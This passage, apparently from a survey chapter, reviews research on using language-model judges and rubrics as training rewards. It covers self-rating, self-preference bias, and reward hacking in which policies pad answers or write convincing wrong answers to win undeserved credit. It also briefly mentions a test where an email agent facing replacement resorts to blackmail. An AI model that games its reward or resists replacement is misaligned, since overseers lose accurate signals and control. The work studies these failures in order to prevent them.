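A more relevant test is whether the judge puts the policy's own answers in the right order. Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the best of several answers from a policy that wasn't in training. On average, the chosen answer scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judge picked from four, and 17.2 points higher when it picked from 40. One judge, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, chose answers that beat a single answer in every setting, even though that model gave a lot of undeserved credit in Mahmoud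 and colleagues' comparison. A lenient judge can still rank answers well if it is about equally lenient with all of them.

A developer can test a judge by having it choose the best of 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, then asking experts to compare its choices with randomly picked answers. This costs much less than training a policy, but it can only reveal errors on answers that the policy already writes, not on those it learns to write later.

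## Letting a model rate its own outputs

The easiest judge for a developer to obtain is the model it is already training. DeepSeek uses the policy as the judge for V4, which avoids running a second model. But the policy can't correct mistakes it fails to detect. If it has wrongly learned that aspirin is safe for a feverish child, it may recommend aspirin to the parent and then rate that advice highly.

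### Which copy does the judging

A developer can use the current policy as the judge, so the same parameters generate and grade the answers. The judge then changes with every update. It may judge better as the policy improves, or it may become more lenient.

Another option is to freeze a copy of the policy before training and use it as the judge throughout. The standard stays fixed, but the judge never improves, and over thousands of updates the policy can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

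The judge can also be another model from the policy's family, such as a larger one. It may know more than the policy, but the two models learned from much the same data and probably share some mistakes. Even a rival company's model may have some connection to the policy. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that most models probably share some training data or have learned from each other's outputs.

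### From Constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, used a model's judgments of its own answers in two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request.
2. It criticizes its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it.
3. The researchers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each new prompt, and a related language model picks the less harmful one according to a principle.
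5. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

People still wrote the principles and supplied the preferences about helpfulness. Human raters found the final models less harmful than ones trained on human ratings of harm.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta had a 70-billion-parameter model score its own answers instead of using a separate reward model. The model wrote new prompts, answered each one four times and scored every answer from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained the next version on pairs of the best and worst answers to each prompt, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. That version produced the next batch of training data in the same way.

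After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain. The scoring instructions were the same for every prompt, so they didn't specify what a particular answer should contain.

### Adding a rubric for each prompt

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, gave the self-judge this missing information. They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' criteria. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt. The judge then checked every criterion separately, and GRPO used the weighted scores. The researchers compared a frozen copy of the starting model with the current policy as the judge, and tested the results on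 1,000 harder HealthBench conversations:

| Judge during training | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.147 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 0.446 |
| Current policy | 0.486 |
| Current policy, with more random sampling of verdicts | 0.500 |

GPT-4.1 gave these scores, so the gains don't depend on the policy's ratings of its own answers. Using a separate judge matters because the starting model scored its own answers at 0.288, almost twice what GPT-4.1 gave them.

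Most of the improvement came from training on the physicians' criteria, since even rating with the frozen copy raised the score by 0.30. Rating with the current policy instead added another 0.04 to 0.05. It also made each training step 25% to 35% shorter and halved the number of processors, because the frozen copy had needed as many as the training itself.

Ye and colleagues attribute the additional gain to the policy's judging, which improved as its answers grew longer. But the longer answers were less concise and harder to read. Earlier medical experiments showed that adding up scores on separate criteria can reward an answer for covering more even when its most important advice gets worse. Ye and colleagues used the same kind of criteria for testing as for training, and no physician compared the final answers.

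In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and had people evaluate the results. A model first extracted research goals and matching rubrics from published papers. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote a plan for each goal without seeing the rubric, and a frozen copy of the starting model used the rubric to score the plan. Machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation, preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric items. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they would lead to better research.

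A version of Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the most lenient judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, so this is further evidence that a lenient judge can rank answers well enough to train on.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-rating at a larger scale for Kimi K2, released in 2025. The model compares its own answers in pairs, using a few general criteria and others that people wrote for particular kinds of request. To keep the judge accurate, Moonshot also trains it on tasks with verifiable rewards. The company didn't report how much self-rating contributed to K2's performance, but it warned that the criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

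### Why judging can be easier than answering

Self-rating can only help if the model is better at judging answers than at writing them. This is plausible, since many people can spot a good argument they wouldn't have thought of. A model answering the parent has to include, out of everything it could say, the fact that the dose depends on the child's weight, while a model judging the reply only has to check whether that fact is there.

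Qwen3-32B had a large gap between its ability to grade answers and its ability to write them. Before training, its grading had a macro-F1 of 0.670 against physicians, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.709, but its own answers scored only 0.147 on HealthBench Hard. The two scales aren't comparable, but the model could clearly recognize many things that it usually left out of its own answers.

A rubric can also contain knowledge that the model lacks, such as a doctor's criterion against aspirin. Training then teaches the policy something new, which the self-judge only passes on from the rubric.

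Researchers can separate these two explanations by having the model write the rubric as well, which keeps expert knowledge out of the rubric. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model earned rewards only for reasoning that met criteria it had proposed itself, and its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose steadily. With random numbers as rewards, accuracy did not improve and sometimes dropped suddenly. The model's own criteria therefore carried a useful signal, at least for reasoning.

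*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compared self-written rubrics with those of a stronger model, Kimi, on tasks where a program could check success:

| Who writes the rubric | Who applies it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Policy | 71.41% |
| Policy | Policy | 72.26% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10% |
| Policy, trained to write rubrics | Policy | 74.84% |

The first three results are too close together to rank. The last is more interesting because the policy learned to write rubrics that separated verified successes from failures, which reintroduced information from outside the model. Rewarding rubrics only for spreading out the scores gave worse results, since a rubric can separate answers by something irrelevant. Medical advice and fiction would have no verified successes to learn from.

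A policy that writes its own rubric also has an incentive to make that rubric easy to satisfy. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes this risk in a system where the policy writes criteria before its answer and earns a reward for meeting them. The policy could write "Mentions fever" as its only criterion and earn the full reward by mentioning fever. To discourage this, the system also rewards the answer for meeting a reference rubric that the policy did not write.

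### Generating the whole course from a specification

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, October 2026) used the model for almost every step. The researchers, at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, started with a document describing how an AI system should behave, which they adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Qwen 3.6-27B then wrote 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas, in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether somebody had authorized an action. It also wrote the rubrics, checked them against the document and judged the answers.

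The reward was the share of rubric criteria met, multiplied by the share of the document's sections that the answer complied with, so a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on the other. The table shows results on two outside tests, where lower is better. One measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using tools. The other measures how often an email agent about to be replaced resorts to acts such as blackmail.

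| Training | Harmful tool use | Misconduct by the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 79.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-rating | 14.9 | 9.0% |
| Imitating its own best answers | 14.8 | 3.8% |

Harmful tool use rose to 26.7 when the reward used only the document score, and the email agent hardly improved when the reward used only the rubric score.

For the last row, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the document in view, then was trained to imitate the one the judge picked as best. This worked at least as well as reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit may come from teaching the model to behave as it already does just after reading the document. Training also made the model slightly worse at some other tasks. Imitation lowered accuracy on a difficult science exam from 85.2% to 82.0%, and reinforcement learning lowered the share of prompts on which the model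 followed every formatting instruction from 91.5% to 88.4%.

Zhang and colleagues' method also outperformed a self-generated version of Constitutional AI's first stage, but the comparison is less informative than it looks because that version was trained on simpler prompts without the paired dilemmas.

### When self-rating collapses

The clearest failures occur when the reward contains no outside information. One such method samples several answers to a maths problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. If nine of sixteen answers are "12", training makes "12" more likely whether or not it is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes how the model ends up giving its initial majority answer every time. Sampling answers more randomly changes how fast this happens but doesn't prevent it.

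Rewarding the model's confidence in its own words has a similar effect. In *Two is better than one* (2026), this reward, used alone, reduced the outputs to templates of about 100 tokens. Open-ended answers can't be counted like votes, but a judge that gives higher scores to familiar phrasing could narrow a policy's writing in the same way.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a self-judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers and was trained with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. Zhou made the model answer without working through the problems, which kept its accuracy low, and checked the final answers against a key the model never saw.

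| | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model accepts as correct | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted by the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong answers accepted by all three | 44% | 55% |

The model learned to write more convincing wrong answers, and these also fooled models from other companies. Checking a self-trained policy with another judge is therefore useful but not conclusive, because that judge may miss the same errors even if it was never used to reward the policy.

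When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's leniency did not change, so the self-judge caused the problem. Zhou also derived how bad the problem can get. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\times\text{FPR} - a\times\text{FNR}$$

Here FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Even if the judge accepts everything, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. It can reach 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, their starting accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. Self-rating is therefore riskiest when the policy is weakest, which is also when a developer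 most wants it to improve.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped. It still accepted 72% of wrong answers, because it tended to reproduce the answer it was judging. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Training with this version of the reward prevented the collapse.

Committing first works in maths because a program can compare two final answers. Medical advice is harder to compare, but a rubric written before the judge sees any answers may help in the same way, by setting the criteria in advance. Zhou didn't test this, and it wouldn't help if the policy wrote the rubric and put the same errors into it.

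The format of the judgment can also cause a collapse. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a judge that learns from a copy of itself. The judge gives a verdict on each rule, and the copy checks its reasoning to produce the reward. When both answered yes or no, the reward rose but accuracy didn't, probably because the copy could repeat the judge's "yes". When the copy gave a score from 0 to 4 instead, higher rewards came with higher accuracy. Updating the copy along with the judge worked better than freezing it, as in the HealthBench experiment.

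### Does a model prefer its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A higher score alone doesn't prove it, because a good model's answers may really be better. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so Qwen looked slightly biased. But a panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if the panel was right, Qwen had underrated its own answers.

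They treat the panel's verdicts as gold judgments, meaning a stand-in for true quality, and define bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{win rate the judge gives itself} - \text{win rate the panel gives it}$$

By this measure, small models are much more biased. A 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and a 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1. The panel agreed with people on 74% of 100 comparisons, so differences of a few points could come from the panel's own errors.

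A judge might also pick its own bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate this from self-preference. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer on questions where that answer was worse than another. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from a different model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement.

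Qwen2.5-7B chose its own inferior answers to everyday requests 37.6% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior answers almost as often, so only 4.9 points of that figure were specific to its own work. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how often judges chose other models' inferior answers explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some judges still favored their own answers. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23.3 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

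*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers of nearly equal quality. Two strong models scored the answers, and the researchers paired those whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the pair appeared. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the judge chose a given answer in similar pairs from other models. Of 20 models, 8 favored their own answers, 9 favored other models' answers and 3 were roughly neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 31 percentage points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 percentage points less often. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be too generous when it judges its own answers.

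### Self-preference with a rubric

Precise criteria might be expected to leave little room for favoritism, but Pombal and colleagues found that they don't remove it. They looked only at criteria that an answer fails and measured how often a judge wrongly marks them as met. They call this the overestimation rate, *O*. Their ratio compares the judge's rate for its own answers with its average rate for models from other families:

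$$\text{ratio} = \frac{O(\text{judge, own answers})}{\text{average of } O(\text{judge, unrelated models' answers})}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook a failure in its own answers. The ratio was measured on LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a hidden test that a program can run, and on HealthBench. HealthBench has no answer key, so the majority verdict of five large models served as the standard there.

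| Judge | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, where 97% of its verdicts were right. It probably accepted so little of the other models' failing code that even a moderate rate of accepting its own failing code produced a very high ratio.

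GPT-5's failures might also be harder to detect, because it makes fewer simple mistakes. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, but zero in the easiest. General difficulty therefore can't fully explain the ratio, but GPT-5 might still find its own failures particularly hard to detect. If a model misunderstands a problem, it may write code that fails a test and then misjudge the code for the same reason.

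On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than the standard did, after correcting for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, which are the kinds of criteria that matter for the parent's question.

The evidence that judges favor other models from their own family is weaker. The two larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges overrated it by about as much (3.2 to 4.9 points).

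Chae and colleagues' experiment with story ingredients showed that an "own" label raises scores. They also had the ten judges rate the same material without labels. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers corrected for quality and strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

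Labels also affected scores in a second test, which used research proposals. Proposals labeled as the judge's own scored 0.2 points higher overall on a ten-point scale, regardless of who had written them. Their feasibility scores were 0.1 points lower, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every measure.

### What reduces self-preference

Most of these studies compare a model's answers with other models' answers. In GRPO with self-rating, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus that the judge gives equally to all of them has no effect. The harm comes from unequal errors, as when the judge overlooks bad advice in one reply but not in another. For training, it hardly matters whether favoritism or a blind spot caused the error, because the bad advice gets the same undeserved reward.

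Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly for evaluation:

| Remedy | Tested by | Result | Drawback in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite all answers in one style | Chen and colleagues | Bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B | Every answer needs rewriting, and good style earns nothing |
| Fine-tune both models on the same data | Chen and colleagues | Bias of 2.1 and 1.1 points, against 6.1 and 7.6 for versions trained on different data | The models may come to share more mistakes |
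| Take the majority vote of five model families | Pombal and colleagues | Less self-preference, but not zero | Five judges cost far more than one |
| Compare answers on five separate qualities | Yang and colleagues | Bias fell by 31.5% on average for four biased judges | Longer judgments |
| Reason before the verdict | Roytburg and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | No reliable improvement, and sometimes more bias | Longer judgments |

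One judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, accounts for much of the average reduction in bias from comparing separate qualities. Its bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges' bias must have fallen by less than 20% on average.

Improving the judge's knowledge may be a better approach to self-rating than disguising who wrote the answers. Ye and colleagues tried this by adding 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data, so that the policy also learned to judge. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter version's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 0.354 to 0.380. However, its training broke down after about 600 steps, and it began producing repetitive text. The 32-billion-parameter version got worse, possibly because it already judged well enough and the extra task interfered.

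A developer can also use a panel once, before training, to find criteria that a self-judge is likely to misapply. On a test of simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference by removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed. In medicine, having a doctor reword such criteria would be safer than deleting them, since some may cover when a child needs emergency care.

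## How training exploits the judge and the rubric

Training can reward kinds of answers that were missing from earlier tests of the judge. Researchers can detect the resulting harm only if they have a second measure of quality that is not used in the reward.

### How quality rises, peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before rubrics became a common reward. Because human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the "gold reward", as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preference labels, and then optimized policies against these proxies.

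The gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. With reinforcement learning, it followed this formula closely:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further training lowers it. Quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 2 and β is 1, the peak comes at about 2.7, and halving β moves it to about 20. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More preference data also helped. A penalty for drifting from the original policy did no better than stopping earlier.

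Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose proxy scores are true quality plus independent noise, and both have bell-shaped distributions of equal width. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score would then be a real gain in quality, so quality would still rise, only more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because the policy began to write answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

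*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage after true quality peaks, when further gains in proxy reward come with lower true quality. Before the peak, true quality may rise more slowly than the reward, so a growing gap between the two doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, tests for the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, with identical settings, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each subject, one copy had a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other had a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference judges were the three models that had tested the candidate judges before training. They marked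 the same answers with the same rubrics but never supplied a reward.

A rising reward can mix real improvement with exploitation of the judge's mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 updates. They looked for new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous check and now accepted. The exploitation rate is the share of this credit that all three reference judges reject:

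$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credit that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credit}}$$

Suppose the reply to the parent of the feverish two-year-old newly earns credit for naming a warning sign (weight 1.0) and for dosing by body weight (weight 0.7). The reply does give the dosing advice, but its only "warning sign" is a suggestion to watch for anything unusual. If all three reference judges reject the warning sign, the exploitation rate is 1.0 ÷ 1.7, or 59%.

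| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. These rates of undeserved credit are much higher than GPT-4o-mini's error rates before training because they exclude everything the policy already got credit for. The rates can also rise without the judge making more mistakes, because less of the new credit is deserved once the policy has made most of the real improvements within its reach.

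The measure is conservative in one way, since it doesn't count a criterion as exploited if even one reference judge accepts it. But the reference judges also make mistakes. On 200 prompts with verdicts from medical and science experts, their macro-F1 ranged from 0.794 to 0.813, while GPT-OSS-120B, the "strong" judge, scored about 0.80. Because it was about as accurate as the reference judges, some of its apparent errors may be theirs. GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse, at 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science.

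Training with the weak judge produced real gains at first. The medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 over the first 200 updates, then slipped to 0.277 by update 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not reveal the decline.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a much larger decline in one case. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 updates. Claude costs about 20 times as much, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every answer. During medical training, the policy's HealthBench Hard score as graded by Claude peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini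 climbed to 72%. During science training, the policy's score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, which a fixed difference in strictness wouldn't explain. The answers also changed in ways that fit Claude's lower scores. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

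Larger policies exploited the weak judge too. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reference judges gave the larger policies higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. In Gao and colleagues' earlier work with reward models, a 6-billion-parameter policy similarly peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the same rise at three sizes.

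### Three ways to accept an unmet criterion

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases of undeserved new credit. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described what the training judge had failed to enforce. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these descriptions into three types of error. For the parent's question, they might look like this:

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the reply contains |
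|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to dose by weight and gives the maximum number of doses per day | "Check the packet for the dose for her weight." |
| Accepting content that the reply only implies | 34.6% | Tells the parent to call an ambulance if the child is hard to wake | "Keep a close eye on her and get help if you're worried." |
| Accepting a loose match in topic | 29.4% | Says that trouble breathing needs urgent care | "A fever can make a child breathe a little faster." |

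A hurried human marker could easily make any of these mistakes. The mistake about breathing is the most dangerous, because the reply earns credit for a warning even though it may reassure a parent whose child needs help.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed between subjects or during training. So the policy wrote more and more answers that nearly met a criterion, rather than moving on to stranger tricks. Mahmoud and colleagues take the stable mix as a sign that these weaknesses are common to model judges in general. That seems plausible, although one model described all the errors, which may have made them look more alike than they were.

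### When the judge follows an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that made none of these errors could reward worse answers if the rubric left something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

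The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A strong judge reduced the fall in ratings but didn't prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points after medical training with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. After science training, it fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one.

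Mahmoud and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with what the rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear wording, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria about what an answer should avoid, such as false statements, made up only 8.6%. This imbalance can easily arise because a doctor can list the facts a good reply needs but can't list every way a reply might mislead or ramble.

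A policy can raise its score under such a rubric by adding material. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A sentence telling the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so the policy can earn that credit with little effort. Specific factual statements, which require knowledge, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

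Mahmoud and colleagues then followed individual prompts through eight saved versions of the policy. They compared each prompt only with itself, because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the pattern in a comparison across prompts. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

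This evidence is correlational. Rubric scores, length and errors all rose during the same training run, so they would correlate even if none of them caused the others. A direct test would be to train a second policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria and see whether quality still fell.

The comparison with HealthBench doesn't fill this gap. Absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on its prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects on HealthBench consistent with its better balance. But the policy had trained on the same lopsided rubrics in both cases, and these ratings weren't based on a rubric, so the smaller fall must have some other cause, perhaps the prompts.

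A later experiment, in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), did change the reward. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics from the same collection. With the usual reward for covering the rubric, a judge that did not see the rubric preferred the trained model to the original only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also depended on how many sentences were both correct and necessary, the figure rose to 68.0%, while coverage of the rubric stayed similar. This is much better evidence that the missing penalties matter. However, the judge's instructions also stressed accuracy and concision, so the new reward was closer to the test's standard.

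The harm depends on how a reward combines its criteria as well as on which criteria are missing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the existing criteria undid part of the harm.

### Are judges without a rubric the right standard?

The conclusion that the policy got worse overall depends on trusting the judges that had no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told these judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of long answer that the training had produced. Instructions that put more emphasis on thoroughness might have given a smaller gap.

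Judges without a rubric can also disagree with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare a trained policy with the untrained model in four subjects. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

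On science tasks, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of judge. On writing tasks, both judges nearly always preferred the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't always make answers look worse to a judge without the rubric.

The evidence of harm is strongest in medicine. Both judges preferred the untrained model there, and the trained policy also did much worse on the physicians' consensus criteria. The strong-judge policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments did improve on HealthBench as a whole, where physicians also wrote the criteria. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that reward the presence of content, so its total score could miss the same faults that the training rubrics miss.

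Neither study had doctors compare the trained and untrained policies' answers, so the evidence that medical quality declined is good but not conclusive. Doctors might accept a long answer because it covers a rare danger, or they might agree that a worried parent would never find the urgent advice in it.

### Planting a bias on purpose

An ordinary judge has many biases, and nobody knows all of them, so it is hard to tell why a policy exploited one and not another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer with the rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer has a planted feature, such as a certain phrase. The reward is

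$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where *r*_clean is the rubric score, *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. Since the system records both parts, researchers can see when the policy begins to collect the bonus without improving its answers. The clean score has errors of its own. When two of the researchers graded answers by hand from 24 points in training, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

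Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In each run, they planted a bias toward one of four features: certain words or phrases, a warm tone, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. They dated the start of hacking to when two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature.

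| Planted bias | Start on HealthBench | Odds ratio | Start on VerInstruct | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Step 68 | 1.02 | No hacking | – |
| Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | No hacking | – | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | Step 478 | 0.53 |

### What makes a bias quick to find

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to appear in good answers or bad ones early in training, before any hacking:

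$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature in good answers}}{\text{odds of the feature in other answers}}$$

Suppose 10% of good replies to the parent praise themselves, compared with 17% of the rest. The odds of self-praise are 0.11 and 0.20, so the odds ratio is about 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise is equally common in both groups.

The policy found biases with low ratios much later. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, the clean score reinforces it along with the good content. The feature then becomes more common, and the bonus reinforces it further. Self-praise has a ratio of 0.54, and the clean score works against its bonus because answers that praise themselves tend to be worse in other ways.

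Self-praise clearly differs from the other biases, but six runs are too few for a finer ranking. The ratios in the table come from the first 60 steps. Over the first 30, the ratio was 0.78 for certain words on HealthBench and 1.01 for the three-part format on VerInstruct, although the policy exploited the words 210 steps before the format.

On HealthBench, the policy began exploiting the planted phrases sooner when the bonus was larger: at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Most real biases are probably worth less than 0.3 and occur alongside others, so these step counts are a poor guide to how soon an ordinary judge would fail.

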